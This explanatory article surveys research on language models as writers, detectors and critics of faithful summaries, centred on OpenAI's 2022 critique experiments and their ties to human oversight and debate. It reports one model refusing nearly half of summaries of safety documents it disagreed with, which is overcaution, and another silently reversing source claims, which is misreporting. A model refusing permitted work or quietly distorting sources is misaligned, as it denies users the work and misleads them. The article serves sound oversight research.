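# Language models as writers and as checkers of faithful summaries

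## Faithful summaries and how writing and checking them are scored

Automatic summarization uses software to shorten a long text while keeping its main content. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write summaries of news stories, meetings, health records and scientific papers. People also use these models to check whether a finished summary is supported by its source. Whether checking is easier than writing, as one might expect, and by how much, depends heavily on what counts as an error and how researchers score each task.

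A summary is *faithful* when its source supports every statement in it. It is *unfaithful*, also called "inconsistent" or "hallucinated", when at least one statement contradicts the source or has no support there. A statement is *factual* if it is true of the world, and a summary can be faithful without being factual, or the reverse. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary stating that "water is odorless" is factual but unfaithful, while one that repeats the claim about the smell is faithful but false.

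Researchers disagree about whether a summary may add true facts that are missing from its source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, describe a news article about the race for mayor of London that never gives the year of the election. One early model correctly added "2016". They considered such additions acceptable if they improved the summary, and noted that the field had no agreed view. The question made little practical difference at the time, because over 90% of the unfaithful material from their best system was also false. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, count a summary as faithful only if the source entails it, meaning that nobody could accept the source and consistently reject the summary.

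The distinction matters when the source is wrong. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in each pair were the same except that one made a claim that models accept and the other made the opposite claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, faithfully summarized about 99% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of the others. That gap of 32.3 percentage points was the largest of any model under a plain instruction to summarize. However, the researchers counted refusals as failures, so the gap does not measure only unfaithful summaries. Claude refused to summarize 46.6% of the safety-related documents and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3% of them. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9%.

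A second experiment found almost no such effect. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) falsified some of the facts in small structured sets about Czech and Slovak matters, then had nine models turn the sets into sentences. Faithfulness fell by 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. The two results probably conflict less than they seem to. The best of the nine models correctly sorted the inputs into true, false and fictional only 54% of the time, so the models often had no firm belief for the input to contradict. Zahraei and colleagues also found that the gap nearly disappeared on topics where models have no confident view.

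### Kinds of error, and a worked example

Unfaithful statements come in two kinds. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a summary sentence *contradicts* the source if the source entails its negation. It is an *unsupported addition* if the source entails neither the sentence nor its negation, though the paper puts additions that follow from the source with the help of outside knowledge in a separate category. Many papers call roughly this division "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but they don't all draw the boundary in the same place. Maynez and colleagues define an intrinsic error as one that garbles material from the source, even if the source merely fails to confirm the result, while Bao and colleagues define it as one that the source contradicts.

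A summary can be faithful even if it leaves out the most important thing in a text. The annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a sentence as factually consistent even if it omits some or all of the details, and *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (2024) treats omission as a separate type of error.

An invented news item shows the differences.

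> The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street swimming pool in March. An engineer's report put the cost of repairing its roof at 400,000 euros. One councillor, Ana Reis, voted against the closure. The council will decide in June whether to build a new pool. About 200 children have lessons at Mill Street each week.

| | Summary | Relation to the source |
|---|---|---|
| A | The council voted to close the Mill Street pool in March and will decide in June whether to build another. | Faithful |
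| B | The council voted to close the Mill Street pool in June. | Unfaithful: contradicts the source |
| C | The council voted to close the Mill Street pool, built in 1974, in March. | Unfaithful: the source has no building date |
| D | An engineer's report put the cost of repairing the Mill Street pool's roof at 400,000 euros. | Faithful, but omits the closure |

A model acting as a *writer* gets the five sentences and produces something like A. Because it selects what to include, it can leave out anything it might get wrong. Maynez and colleagues point out that the first sentence of a document always follows from the document. A writer that copied only the line about Tuesday's vote would score perfectly on faithfulness, so that score means little without some measure of how informative the summaries are.

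A model in the role of *detector* gets the source and one finished summary, and judges whether the summary is faithful. It doesn't choose what to check. To catch B, it has to notice that the source contains two months and match each to the right event. C is difficult for a different reason. There is no sentence to compare with "built in 1974", so the detector must go through the whole item to establish that a date is missing. It should judge both A and D faithful.

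A *critique* is a written statement of a specific flaw, so it requires more than a verdict. A good critique of B would be that the pool closes in March and that June is when the council decides about a new one. A detector could score a point for calling B unfaithful even if its reason was useless, such as that B leaves out Ana Reis. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5-turbo beat Claude 1.3 by 5 to 10 points at yes-or-no detection on simple test cases but gave only about half as many correct explanations.

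Some researchers judge summaries on more than faithfulness. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments at OpenAI in which a judging model, called a discriminator, decides whether a summary has any flaw. One example is a summary of a story's setting that is flawed because it doesn't mention that the story takes place in a video game. By that standard, D is a bad summary too. Most of the model-written critiques in these experiments were about missing content, so the results mix faithfulness with completeness.

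### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector checks 100 summaries, 20 unfaithful and 80 faithful. It flags 12 of the unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 8 of the faithful ones.

- *Recall* is the share of unfaithful summaries that it flags: 12 of 20, or 60%.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of faithful summaries that it flags: 8 of 80, or 10%.
- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and the share of faithful summaries that it accepts: (60% + 90%) / 2 = 75%.

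Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would be higher here, at 84%. But a detector that accepted everything would reach 80% without catching any errors, while its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

Always answering "unfaithful" can also inflate plain accuracy. SummEdits, a widely used test by Laban and colleagues, contains 6,348 summaries, of which 37% are faithful. A program that called every summary unfaithful would be right on 63% of them, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the average of 100% on the unfaithful summaries and 0% on the faithful ones. Across the six test sets in the *SummaC* (2021) benchmark, the share of positive cases ranges from 6% to 91%, so plain accuracy would hardly be comparable from one set to the next.

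Balanced accuracy doesn't show how a detector's mistakes divide between missed errors and false alarms. A detector with 60% recall and 10% false alarms gets the same 75% as one with 90% recall and 40% false alarms, though the second would give an editor four times as many needless warnings. Both rates are worth checking where possible.

All these figures are calculated as if the labels were correct, but the labels come from people, who sometimes disagree. Suppose a fifth summary said the council closed the pool *because of* the repair bill. The source mentions the vote and the bill next to each other but never connects them. Readers will disagree about whether the source implies the connection or the summary added it.

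*Annotator agreement* measures how often people give the same summary the same label, usually with a correction for chance. Suppose two people each call 80 of 100 summaries faithful and agree on 90. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of annotators.

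Borderline cases lower agreement between annotators considerably. Laban and colleagues got an average kappa of 0.82 with a "borderline" label, and 0.92 after removing every summary that anyone had called borderline. Bao and colleagues got an alpha of 0.748 on the clear-cut labels and 0.58 when they included the grey areas. Low agreement makes any detector's score harder to interpret, because some of the detector's "mistakes" will be defensible readings.

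### Putting the two jobs on one scale

Suppose 5% of a model's summaries are unfaithful, and the same model has a balanced accuracy of 80% as a detector. The difference between 95% and 80% doesn't show that the model writes better than it checks, because a detector that accepted all of that model's summaries would also be right 95% of the time.

The two numbers are also measured on different material. Testers often pick hard summaries on purpose, which lowers a detector's score but doesn't affect how the writer does on ordinary texts. A writer's error rate also depends on whether it is counted per sentence or per summary. If 6% of a writer's sentences are unfaithful and the errors are independent, about 27% of its five-sentence summaries contain at least one unfaithful sentence.

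One remedy is to let the detector choose among the writer's samples and measure how much the output improves. In this method, called *best-of-N*, the writer produces N summaries of the same source and a judge keeps the one it scores highest. Suppose a writer produces an unfaithful summary 20% of the time and we draw two summaries per source. If the errors are independent, both summaries are faithful in 64% of cases and both are unfaithful in 4%. The choice matters only in the remaining 32%, where one is faithful and the other is not. Choosing at random leaves 20% of the chosen summaries unfaithful, while choosing with a perfect detector leaves 4%.

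The detector with 60% recall and 10% false alarms falls in between. In a mixed pair, it flags only the bad summary 54% of the time (0.6 × 0.9). It gives both summaries the same verdict 42% of the time and picks one at random, and in the remaining 4% it picks the bad one. It is therefore correct 75% of the time, which equals its balanced accuracy. The two are equal for any yes-or-no detector whose errors on the two summaries are independent. The share of unfaithful summaries drops from 20% to 12%, so the detector's skill now shows up as an improvement in writing. In practice, a model's summaries of the same source tend to share errors, which leaves fewer mixed pairs and less to gain.

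Maynez and colleagues tried something close to this in 2020. They had an entailment model choose among four summaries, one from each of four systems, and 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. Saunders and colleagues used best-of-N, mostly with N = 2, for their whole comparison of writing, judging and criticizing. One reason was that a judge scored on many different questions can gain accuracy partly by recognizing which questions are hard, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

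The other remedy is to test one model in both roles on the same texts, with the same people applying the same definitions, as Ding and colleagues did with GPT-5. This removes differences in material and standards. The writer still has one error rate and the detector has two rates, so it is more useful to ask how many of the writer's errors the detector would catch and how many good sentences it would flag.

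The answer matters because many training methods assume that judging is easier than writing. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) describes a loop in which a detector marks unsupported passages in a medical summary, a model rewrites them, and the detector checks the new version. The same feedback trains the model to prefer faithful summaries. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a model ranks its own creative writing, and the ranking becomes the reward. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), such methods depend on checking being easier than writing but mostly leave that assumption implicit. The paper also cites reports of tasks where checking is no easier, or is harder.

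Human oversight depends even more on the assumption that checking is easier than writing, because the supervisor may be weaker than the system. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is about getting a usable reward signal in that situation. Saunders and colleagues wanted models to help people judge work they struggle to judge alone, and compared the idea to puzzles whose solutions are easier to verify than to find. They also listed among their limitations that "evaluation is not always easier than generation". If a model misses the same errors when checking that it makes when writing, training on its verdicts will not correct them.

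## OpenAI's comparison of writing, judging and criticizing summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues measured how well the same models could write, judge and criticize summaries. This appears to be the first experiment to compare all three on one task. If a model can tell that a summary is flawed but can't explain the flaw, people who rely on its critiques will miss problems that the model could have flagged. OpenAI's announcement of the results, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), described the goal as getting models to communicate every problem they "know about".

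The task was topic-based summarization, in which the writer covers one named aspect of a text instead of the whole text. OpenAI's contractors wrote over 6,000 topic questions and summaries for more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They chose topics that a reader couldn't cover by searching for keywords. They usually also included one topic that the text didn't mention, for which the correct summary was empty. A former colleague of the team reproduced a randomly chosen example in a discussion post with the same title as the announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*. The model's summary gave the venue of the 1997 Singer Akai Cup and the three national teams that took part. In its critique, the model wrote that the summary should mention the winners.

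### One model in every role

The contractors also judged whether model-written summaries had any flaw, wrote critiques of the flawed ones, and marked model-written critiques as helpful or unhelpful. Saunders and colleagues then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on the contractors' examples of all these tasks together. The same model could then write summaries, detect flaws or write critiques, depending on its input.

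Joint training matters because a detector that did better than a separately trained critic might simply have had better training data. The researchers expected that if one model filled every role, the critic would also know about any mistake that the writer "knows about". The training data was uneven, though, with 31,279 verdicts on topic-based summaries and only 15,277 critiques. It is hard to tell which role this imbalance favoured, since a model can learn more from a written critique than from a yes-or-no verdict.

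The detector wrote no reasoning. The researchers gave the model a text and a summary, asked whether there were any critiques of the summary, and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the score. The critic had to write a critique of every summary, even a perfect one.

The researchers repeated the procedure with five models. Comparing the models by size alone would have been misleading because their pre-training data differed, so the researchers ranked them by their *loss* after fine-tuning, which measures how badly a model predicts the contractors' text. Any trend "across scale" in this experiment is therefore based on five models that differ in more than size.

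### Choosing between two summaries

The main comparison is a form of best-of-N with N = 2. The researchers defined three quantities:

- *G* is the average quality of a single summary from the writer.
- *D* is the average quality when the writer produces N summaries and the detector keeps the one with the lowest probability of a flaw.
- *C* is the average quality when the writer produces N summaries, the critic writes a critique of each, and a person's ratings of those critiques decide which summary to keep.

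The GD gap is D minus G, the GC gap is C minus G, and the CD gap is D minus C. A positive CD gap means that choosing summaries by the detector's scores gives better summaries than choosing them by the critiques.

In the invented swimming pool story, summary A correctly dates the closure to March, and summary B wrongly dates it to June. If the detector gives A a 40% chance of being flawed and B a 55% chance, it keeps A. It would also keep A if the chances were 1% and 99%. The critic writes one critique of each summary. It might write that A is wrong because the pool closes in June, and that B is wrong because the pool closes in March. A person with access to the story rejects the critique of A and accepts the critique of B, so A wins again. If both critiques are valid, the summary with the less severe critique wins.

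The researchers then measured how much better the chosen summaries were. They used ratings from 1 to 7, the share of summaries in which people found no flaw, and the *win rate*, which is how often people prefer the chosen summary to an ordinary one from the same model. G always has a win rate of 50%, because it compares ordinary summaries with each other. This makes it easier to compare models that write at very different levels.

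With N summaries, the win rate can't exceed 1 − 1/(2N), which is 75% for two. Suppose the ordinary summary is the first of the two. Half of the time it is the better one, so a perfect judge keeps it, and comparing it with itself is a tie, which counts as half a win. The other half of the time, the judge picks the second summary, which wins. The total is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. With eight summaries, the limit is about 94%.

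By the same reasoning, a judge that picks the better of two summaries with probability *p* has a win rate of 0.25 + *p*/2. A judge that is right in 70% of pairs has a win rate of 60%, so a GD gap of 10 points represents a fair amount of skill. The GD gap can't exceed 25 points, and ties between summaries of equal quality lower that limit.

If every summary is either good or bad, the win rate is (1 + accuracy after selection − accuracy before selection) / 2. For example, a detector that raises the share of good summaries from 80% to 88% has a win rate of 54%.

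Best-of-N keeps hard questions from distorting the detector's score. It also allows fairer comparisons between models whose summaries are flawed at different rates. Contractors judged fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries to be free of flaws, compared with over 30% of the best models' summaries. A detector that always answered "flawed" would therefore become less accurate as models improved, but its win rate in best-of-2 would stay at 50%.

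Best-of-N also let the researchers test, without training the writer, whether a detector's scores or a critic's comments pick out better summaries. If they do, they might also work as a reward for training the writer.

### Results on summaries and synthetic tasks

The GD and GC gaps on summaries were positive, so both the detector and the critiques picked better summaries than chance. The CD gap was also positive, so the detector did better than the critiques. The GD and GC gaps may have grown slightly with scale, but the CD gap stayed about the same. OpenAI concluded that the models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate".

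The critics improved with scale. When larger models critiqued their own flawed summaries, people rated the critiques as helpful more often, even though larger models' summaries were harder to criticize. The CD gap persisted because the detectors improved too.

Giving the critics more summaries to choose from didn't help much. They picked better summaries from four candidates than from two, but they may have done worse with eight than with four. The results were noisy. A likely reason is that a larger set is more likely to include a summary whose flaw the critic misses, and that summary then looks best. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their critics weren't robust detectors.

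They ran the same comparison on synthetic tasks, where a program could check every answer and every critique:

- In *3-SAT*, the model has to set a list of variables to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. A critique names a condition that fails.
- In *addition*, the model adds two six-digit numbers. If it answers 505,579 + 900,050 with 1,505,629, the critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4.
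- In *RACE*, a set of reading comprehension exams, the model answers multiple-choice questions about a passage. A critique names a wrongly answered question and gives the correct answer.

The CD gap was positive for 3-SAT, as it was for summaries, but negative for addition and RACE, where selecting answers by critique gave better results than selecting them with the detector. For most of the synthetic tasks the gap may have shrunk as models grew, though for RACE it moved in the opposite direction. These trends are harder to interpret than the one for summaries because the researchers trained each synthetic-task model on a different set of answers. They concluded that the gaps depend on the task and that it was unclear whether training could close the CD gap in general.

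The three tasks differ in how much a critic has to find. Each RACE question has only a handful of options, so few critiques are possible. The researchers noted that writing a critique for RACE was easier than knowing when one was needed. A flawed summary might omit or misstate any of dozens of details. The critic has to find the actual flaw and describe it, whereas the detector only has to estimate whether something is wrong.

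### How people help the critic

The critic has one advantage over the detector in this method. A person checks each critique before it counts, so the critic can guess, while the detector's scores are not checked in this way.

Suppose a critic finds the date error in summary B 40% of the time. Its other critiques of B, and all its critiques of the faithful summary A, are invalid. The person rejects all the invalid critiques, so A is the clear choice in 40% of cases. In the other 60%, neither summary has a valid critique, and a random pick is right half the time. The critic is therefore credited with picking the better summary 70% of the time, even if it can't distinguish its valid critiques from its invalid ones. A detector could match that only by ranking the pair correctly 70% of the time on its own.

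Saunders and colleagues described this as a small amount of search against human judgment. They expected the effect to shrink as models got better at predicting which critiques people would accept. They also thought it explained the negative gaps on the synthetic tasks, where a program checked the critiques instead of a person. The critic had the same advantage on summaries and still did worse than the detector, which makes the positive CD gap on that task more convincing.

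The researchers tried giving the critic even more help. They also tried replacing the person with the model itself, which scored how likely each critique was to be valid and helpful.

| Version | Critiques of each summary | Who rates them | Result on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | One | A person | Worse than the detector |
| C with a selected critique | The model writes eight and selects one | A person | Better than C |
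| C with eight critiques | Eight | A person, who sees all of them | Better still, but apparently worse than the detector |
| C without a person | One | The model | About as good as C |
| C without a person, with a selected critique | The model writes eight and selects one | The model | No clear improvement |

Even a person who read eight critiques of each summary didn't seem to do as well as the detector did with a single number, despite spending far more effort.

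The detector may have had its own advantage. The researchers suggested that it might recognize which contractor had written a summary and guess that some contractors' work tends to have more flaws. It could then judge a summary correctly without finding a flaw in it. Models wrote the summaries in the main comparison, so the detector could only do this there if those models had picked up the contractors' individual styles.

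A detector could also use a simpler shortcut that doesn't depend on who wrote the summary. A short summary of a long text has probably left something out, so the detector could learn that people tend to find fault with short summaries, while a critic would still have to name what was missing. If so, part of the CD gap reflects good guessing by the detector rather than knowledge that a better critic could put into words. The 3-SAT result suggests that such shortcuts aren't the whole explanation, since that task had a CD gap but involved no contractors and no choice about what to leave out.

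Critiques can be useful even when there is a CD gap. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that a detector learns from people's verdicts, so it will learn to accept any kind of error that people consistently overlook. A critic might still describe such an error, and a person who had missed it could then confirm it. Their example was a type of software vulnerability that nobody has discovered yet.

### Honest and misleading summaries

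In most of these comparisons, the better summary was chosen by people, who miss flaws. The researchers therefore ran another test in which they knew the answer in advance. A contractor wrote an honest summary and then a misleading one with a deliberate, subtle flaw. The largest model had to pick the honest summary.

The detector judged which summary was honest using its usual score. In the alternative method, the critic wrote several critiques of each summary, and the model scored how helpful each critique was. The summary whose best critique had the lower score counted as the honest one. Nobody checked the critiques, so the critic didn't have the advantage it had in the main comparison.

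Writing more critiques made the choice more accurate, but it never matched the detector's accuracy and seemed to level off. The same contractor wrote both summaries in a pair, so the detector couldn't have done better by recognizing whose work was usually worse. It might still have used another cue, such as a change in how people write when they are trying to mislead.

The researchers thought the helpfulness score was partly to blame, because it may favour nit-picking over serious problems. Their published samples give some support to this. For a summary of Los Angeles's measures against the coronavirus, the model gave a score of 0.89 to the critique that the last sentence was irrelevant, but only 0.78 to the critique that the article never claimed a Navy ship was moving people away from virus hotspots. The second problem is much more serious, because it makes the summary unfaithful. For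 another summary, about a speech on human rights, all five distinct critiques were about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals".

The test was also a trial run for a simple version of *debate*, a proposed way of supervising AI in which one model generates criticism of another's answer and a person judges the criticism. The result suggested that training on helpfulness scores would work less well for summaries than training directly on people's verdicts. Saunders and colleagues didn't rule out better results with larger models or with a score for severity.

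### Later work

No later study seems to have measured all three gaps on summaries. Several have measured parts of the comparison, with different methods.

*SummExecEdit* (Thorat, Laban and Wu, 2024) tested whether models could both detect and explain errors in edited summaries. Claude 3 Opus had the best combined score for detection and explanation, 0.49. It flagged 67% of the 2,121 unfaithful summaries, and its explanations of those it flagged scored 0.73 on average, where 1 is entirely correct and 0.5 partially correct. When the models gave a wrong explanation, they most often blamed an unrelated part of the text.

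These numbers look like a CD gap, but some of the correct flags were probably luck. Claude 3 Opus was right on 71% of all summaries, half of which were faithful, so it must have wrongly flagged about 25% of the faithful ones. A model that flags that many faithful summaries will also flag some unfaithful ones without a valid reason. Models of that generation often couldn't find an error that they had been told was there. When Thorat and colleagues told the models that a summary was unfaithful, the best explanation score was only 0.71.

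In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) treated detecting, criticizing and rewriting as separate skills. They compared a critic that had to decide for itself whether a sentence was wrong with one that saw only sentences that a separate detector had flagged. With fine-tuned versions of the small open model Llama 3, rewriting improved 1% of the topic-focused summaries in the first setup and 17% in the second. With GPT-4 in both roles, the figures were 25% and 21%, so the separate detector no longer helped. The small model seems to have struggled mainly with knowing when to criticize, as in RACE.

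*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match in design. It used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, as writer, scorer and critic of news summaries. Training the critic cut the average error of its quality scores from 2.77 to 0.98 points on a ten-point scale. Revisions based on its critiques also improved summaries more, by 1.12 points instead of 0.25 on a separate quality scale. However, the quality scores treated as true came from another model, and the study tested critiques by revising summaries instead of choosing between them. In the paper's mathematics experiments, rewarding a critic only for successful revisions made its advice more useful but didn't reliably improve its judgments of whether answers were correct.

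Newer models explain their verdicts better. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models check claims against documents in 12 sets of tests, some based on summaries. GPT-5.2's explanations scored 94.4 out of 100, compared with 84.1 for GPT-4o's. A model graded the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, but only when the verdict was correct, so the scores don't measure how often a model detects an error it can't name. The models wrote each explanation before the verdict, an order that Si and colleagues found made little or no difference to the verdicts. In 2022, by contrast, the detector gave a score with no written reasoning.

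The most recent evidence on whether models give the right reasons for their verdicts comes from outside summarization. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) showed models two nearly identical designs for a machine learning experiment, one with a planted flaw, and asked which was sounder. This resembles best-of-2, where the model also chooses between two close alternatives. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both presentation orders for 77.9% of the pairs. The researchers also examined pairs where a model was right in only one order, since luck seemed most likely there. Even in these cases, the more capable models named the planted flaw in over 86% of their correct answers, compared with 75.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If the same holds for summaries, today's best models state a much larger share of the flaws they detect than OpenAI's did in 2022, but nobody seems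 to have tested that directly.

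## Model-written critiques as help for people who judge summaries

Model-written critiques can help people even when a detector is better at picking summaries. In the same 2022 project, Saunders and colleagues tested this by showing critiques to contractors who were looking for flaws in summaries.

### Finding flaws with and without help

Each contractor got a text, a topic and a summary, and wrote as many critiques of the summary as possible, with no time limit. Contractors also rated the summary from 1 to 7 and labelled each flaw by severity and type. The texts ran from 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, or roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. The researchers chose long texts because they expected help to make more difference with them.

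People judged summaries written by the largest model, honest summaries written by contractors, and misleading summaries in which the same contractors had planted a flaw. For each summary, one person worked alone and another saw eight critiques from the largest model, minus any duplicates. This made six conditions, with a different person in each so that nobody had seen the text before. The critiques were ordered by the model's scores for predicted helpfulness, which were also shown. People could copy a critique with one click and then edit it.

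| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that people found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques of misleading summaries that were valid | 73% | 71% |

People with help from model critiques submitted about 50% more critiques. They took slightly longer, but only because they wrote more critiques, each of which took about a minute. In an earlier trial, people working alone found 0.74 flaws per summary in 6.3 minutes. Those given four model critiques found 1.06 in 5.8 minutes, and those given eight found 1.31 in 6.3 minutes.

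When people had help from the model, most of the critiques they submitted were ones it had written, and they edited only 15.3% of those they copied. They copied about as many critiques as people working alone found, so they must have written fewer of their own than people working alone did.

These gains are weaker evidence about faithfulness than they seem, because most of the model's critiques concerned missing content. Most of the extra flaws people found were minor, and they found only modestly more major flaws and false statements. The planted flaws weren't all false statements either. In two of the published samples, the misleading "summary" was just "No answer", although the text covered the topic. People with help still missed 55% of the planted flaws.

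One published sample shows that critiques can help people catch some errors and still leave others unnoticed. In the story, a golf course worker finds a coworker dead. The honest summary wrongly set the scene at a "court". The person working alone gave it 7 out of 7, while the person with help saw a critique about the golf course and marked the error. The model's own summary said the narrator walked to the coworker's cart. The person working alone objected that the narrator runs, and rated the summary 4. The person with help accepted only a complaint about unnecessary detail, and rated it 6. Different people judged each version, so this may be chance, but it would also be expected sometimes if people check the model's critiques instead of the summary.

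### When people accept bad critiques

People who see eight criticisms of a summary might accept some just because they sound plausible. An increase in critiques would then reflect the judges' mistakes rather than additional flaws in the summaries. To check this, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had written the misleading summaries whether each critique was valid. They judged 71% of critiques valid when the judges had help and 73% when they didn't, so help didn't make people much less careful.

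That is good evidence that the extra critiques weren't mostly invalid. But because the invalid share stayed constant while the total grew, the number of invalid critiques also rose, judging from the figures, from about 0.23 per misleading summary without help to about 0.39 with it. The gain was also mostly in finding flaws the authors had planted. Valid critiques that the authors hadn't thought of rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 per summary, which is within the margin of error.

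The bigger limitation is that every summary in this check had a real flaw. Nobody did the same check for good summaries, where there is less to find and an invalid critique does more damage. In the swimming pool story, for example, a reader who skims the source will find the word "June" and may accept the invalid critique of summary A, that the pool closes in June. This critique looks just like a valid critique of summary B, so the reader can only tell them apart by rereading the source, which is the work the critique was supposed to save.

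Critiques about missing content are even harder to reject, because every summary leaves something out. One honest summary in the published samples described asynchronous programming in a single sentence. The person working alone found no flaw in it. The person given model-written critiques copied one saying the summary should explain how tasks share the processor, called this a major flaw, and rated the summary 5 instead of 7. Either judgment is defensible, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 54% to 78% on model-written summaries came from flaws that matter.

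Finding more flaws also doesn't necessarily help people judge summaries better. Before this experiment, the team had tried using critiques to help people choose the better of two summaries, taking the combined judgment of five people as the correct answer. Human-written critiques made individual choices significantly more accurate, but model-written ones produced only a small improvement, within the noise. The researchers dropped that design because detecting any effect took much more labelling.

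### Evidence or verdicts

No later study seems to have repeated the six-condition experiment with newer models. In recent work on news summaries, people more often grade a machine's corrections than receive its help in judging summaries. In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (2025), 25 graduate students rated summaries corrected by two automatic methods. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026), three evaluators compared 50 news summaries before and after correction, without knowing which version was the corrected one.

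People need help with this kind of checking. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 crowd workers marked errors in short highlights of longer descriptions, and only 24% of them passed the attention checks. Experts examined a sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspected that workers marked statements as wrong when they couldn't quickly find them in the source.

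*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed recent test of how to help people check AI-written text. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They checked facts on the web instead of comparing a summary with its source, so the numbers don't apply directly to judging summaries. But the experiment measured the effect of help separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, which OpenAI's experiment could not do.

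An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average worker. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. Jain and colleagues therefore concentrated on those sentences. They compared workers who had no help with nine groups that each saw a different selection of the assistant's output.

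Showing people the search results and quotations without any reasoning or verdict was the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy on these sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the assistant's hidden verdict was correct, people with the quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the quotations did no harm (64.0% and 61.5%).

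Showing the assistant's reasoning and verdict as well helped more when the assistant was right, raising accuracy to as much as 86%. But people did significantly worse than those without help when the assistant was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that people given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

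A critique is closer to reasoning with a verdict than to a bare quotation, and OpenAI's contractors saw a score next to each critique. Results from Jain and colleagues suggest that this format would help people most with flawed summaries and mislead them most about good ones. A critic could avoid some of this problem by quoting the relevant passage and letting the reader decide. When OpenAI's team added quotations to critiques, people saved a little under a minute but didn't find more flaws. Highlighting the wording that a critique shared with the text saved almost as much time.

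The benefit of help also faded as the online workers gained practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations then made no significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the assistant's full output with its confidence made people less accurate. Accepting the assistant's verdicts where it was confident, and having people judge the remaining 15% or so of sentences, remained effective. In the earlier rounds, this arrangement was right 89.3% of the time when people worked without help and 91.3% when they had the quotations. Both figures combine several people's verdicts on each sentence.

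Some summarization researchers now show people evidence first and give them models' verdicts only when needed. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), people checking a fact from a summary saw highlights on the quarter of the source sentences most similar to it. They could ask models about difficult cases, but had to consult at least three before deciding. Highlighting helps people find contradictions, such as the wrong month in summary B, because the source sentence with the right month is likely to be highlighted. It helps less with additions, such as the building date in summary C.

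In other studies, the model does the checking and people review a sample. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), GPT-5.5 labelled each sentence of AI-written news summaries as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Its labels matched human labels on 94% of 880 sentences. Two people had first labelled 269 of those sentences independently, and they agreed on 87%. When a model agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, people have less to add on ordinary news summaries. Their help is probably more useful on the minority of difficult cases, as it was for Jain and colleagues.

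### Rewriting summaries from critiques

Models can also use critiques to improve summaries without a human judge. Saunders and colleagues had their models rewrite summaries either directly or in response to a critique. A model could keep its original summary if it scored the new version as worse. For comparison, the researchers also ran best-of-8 with each model as its own judge.

Rewriting improved summaries by the larger models but did little or nothing for those by the smaller ones. Critiques seemed to beat direct rewriting only when the model wrote several and used the one it considered most helpful. Even then, the result was about as good as picking the best of eight new summaries, which took roughly the same computing power. Directly rewriting a summary eight times and keeping the best version may have worked better. The critiques contained useful information, but a model that judged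 summaries reasonably well could do as well by making several attempts and keeping the best.

Later work supports critiques more strongly, at least when the aim is faithfulness. *MAMM-Refine* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, on three sets of summaries. The table shows the average faithfulness of the summaries' sentences on a 100-point scale, as scored by MiniCheck, a small model trained to compare sentences with documents.

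| | Interviews | Meetings | Texts from chatbot requests |
|---|---|---|---|
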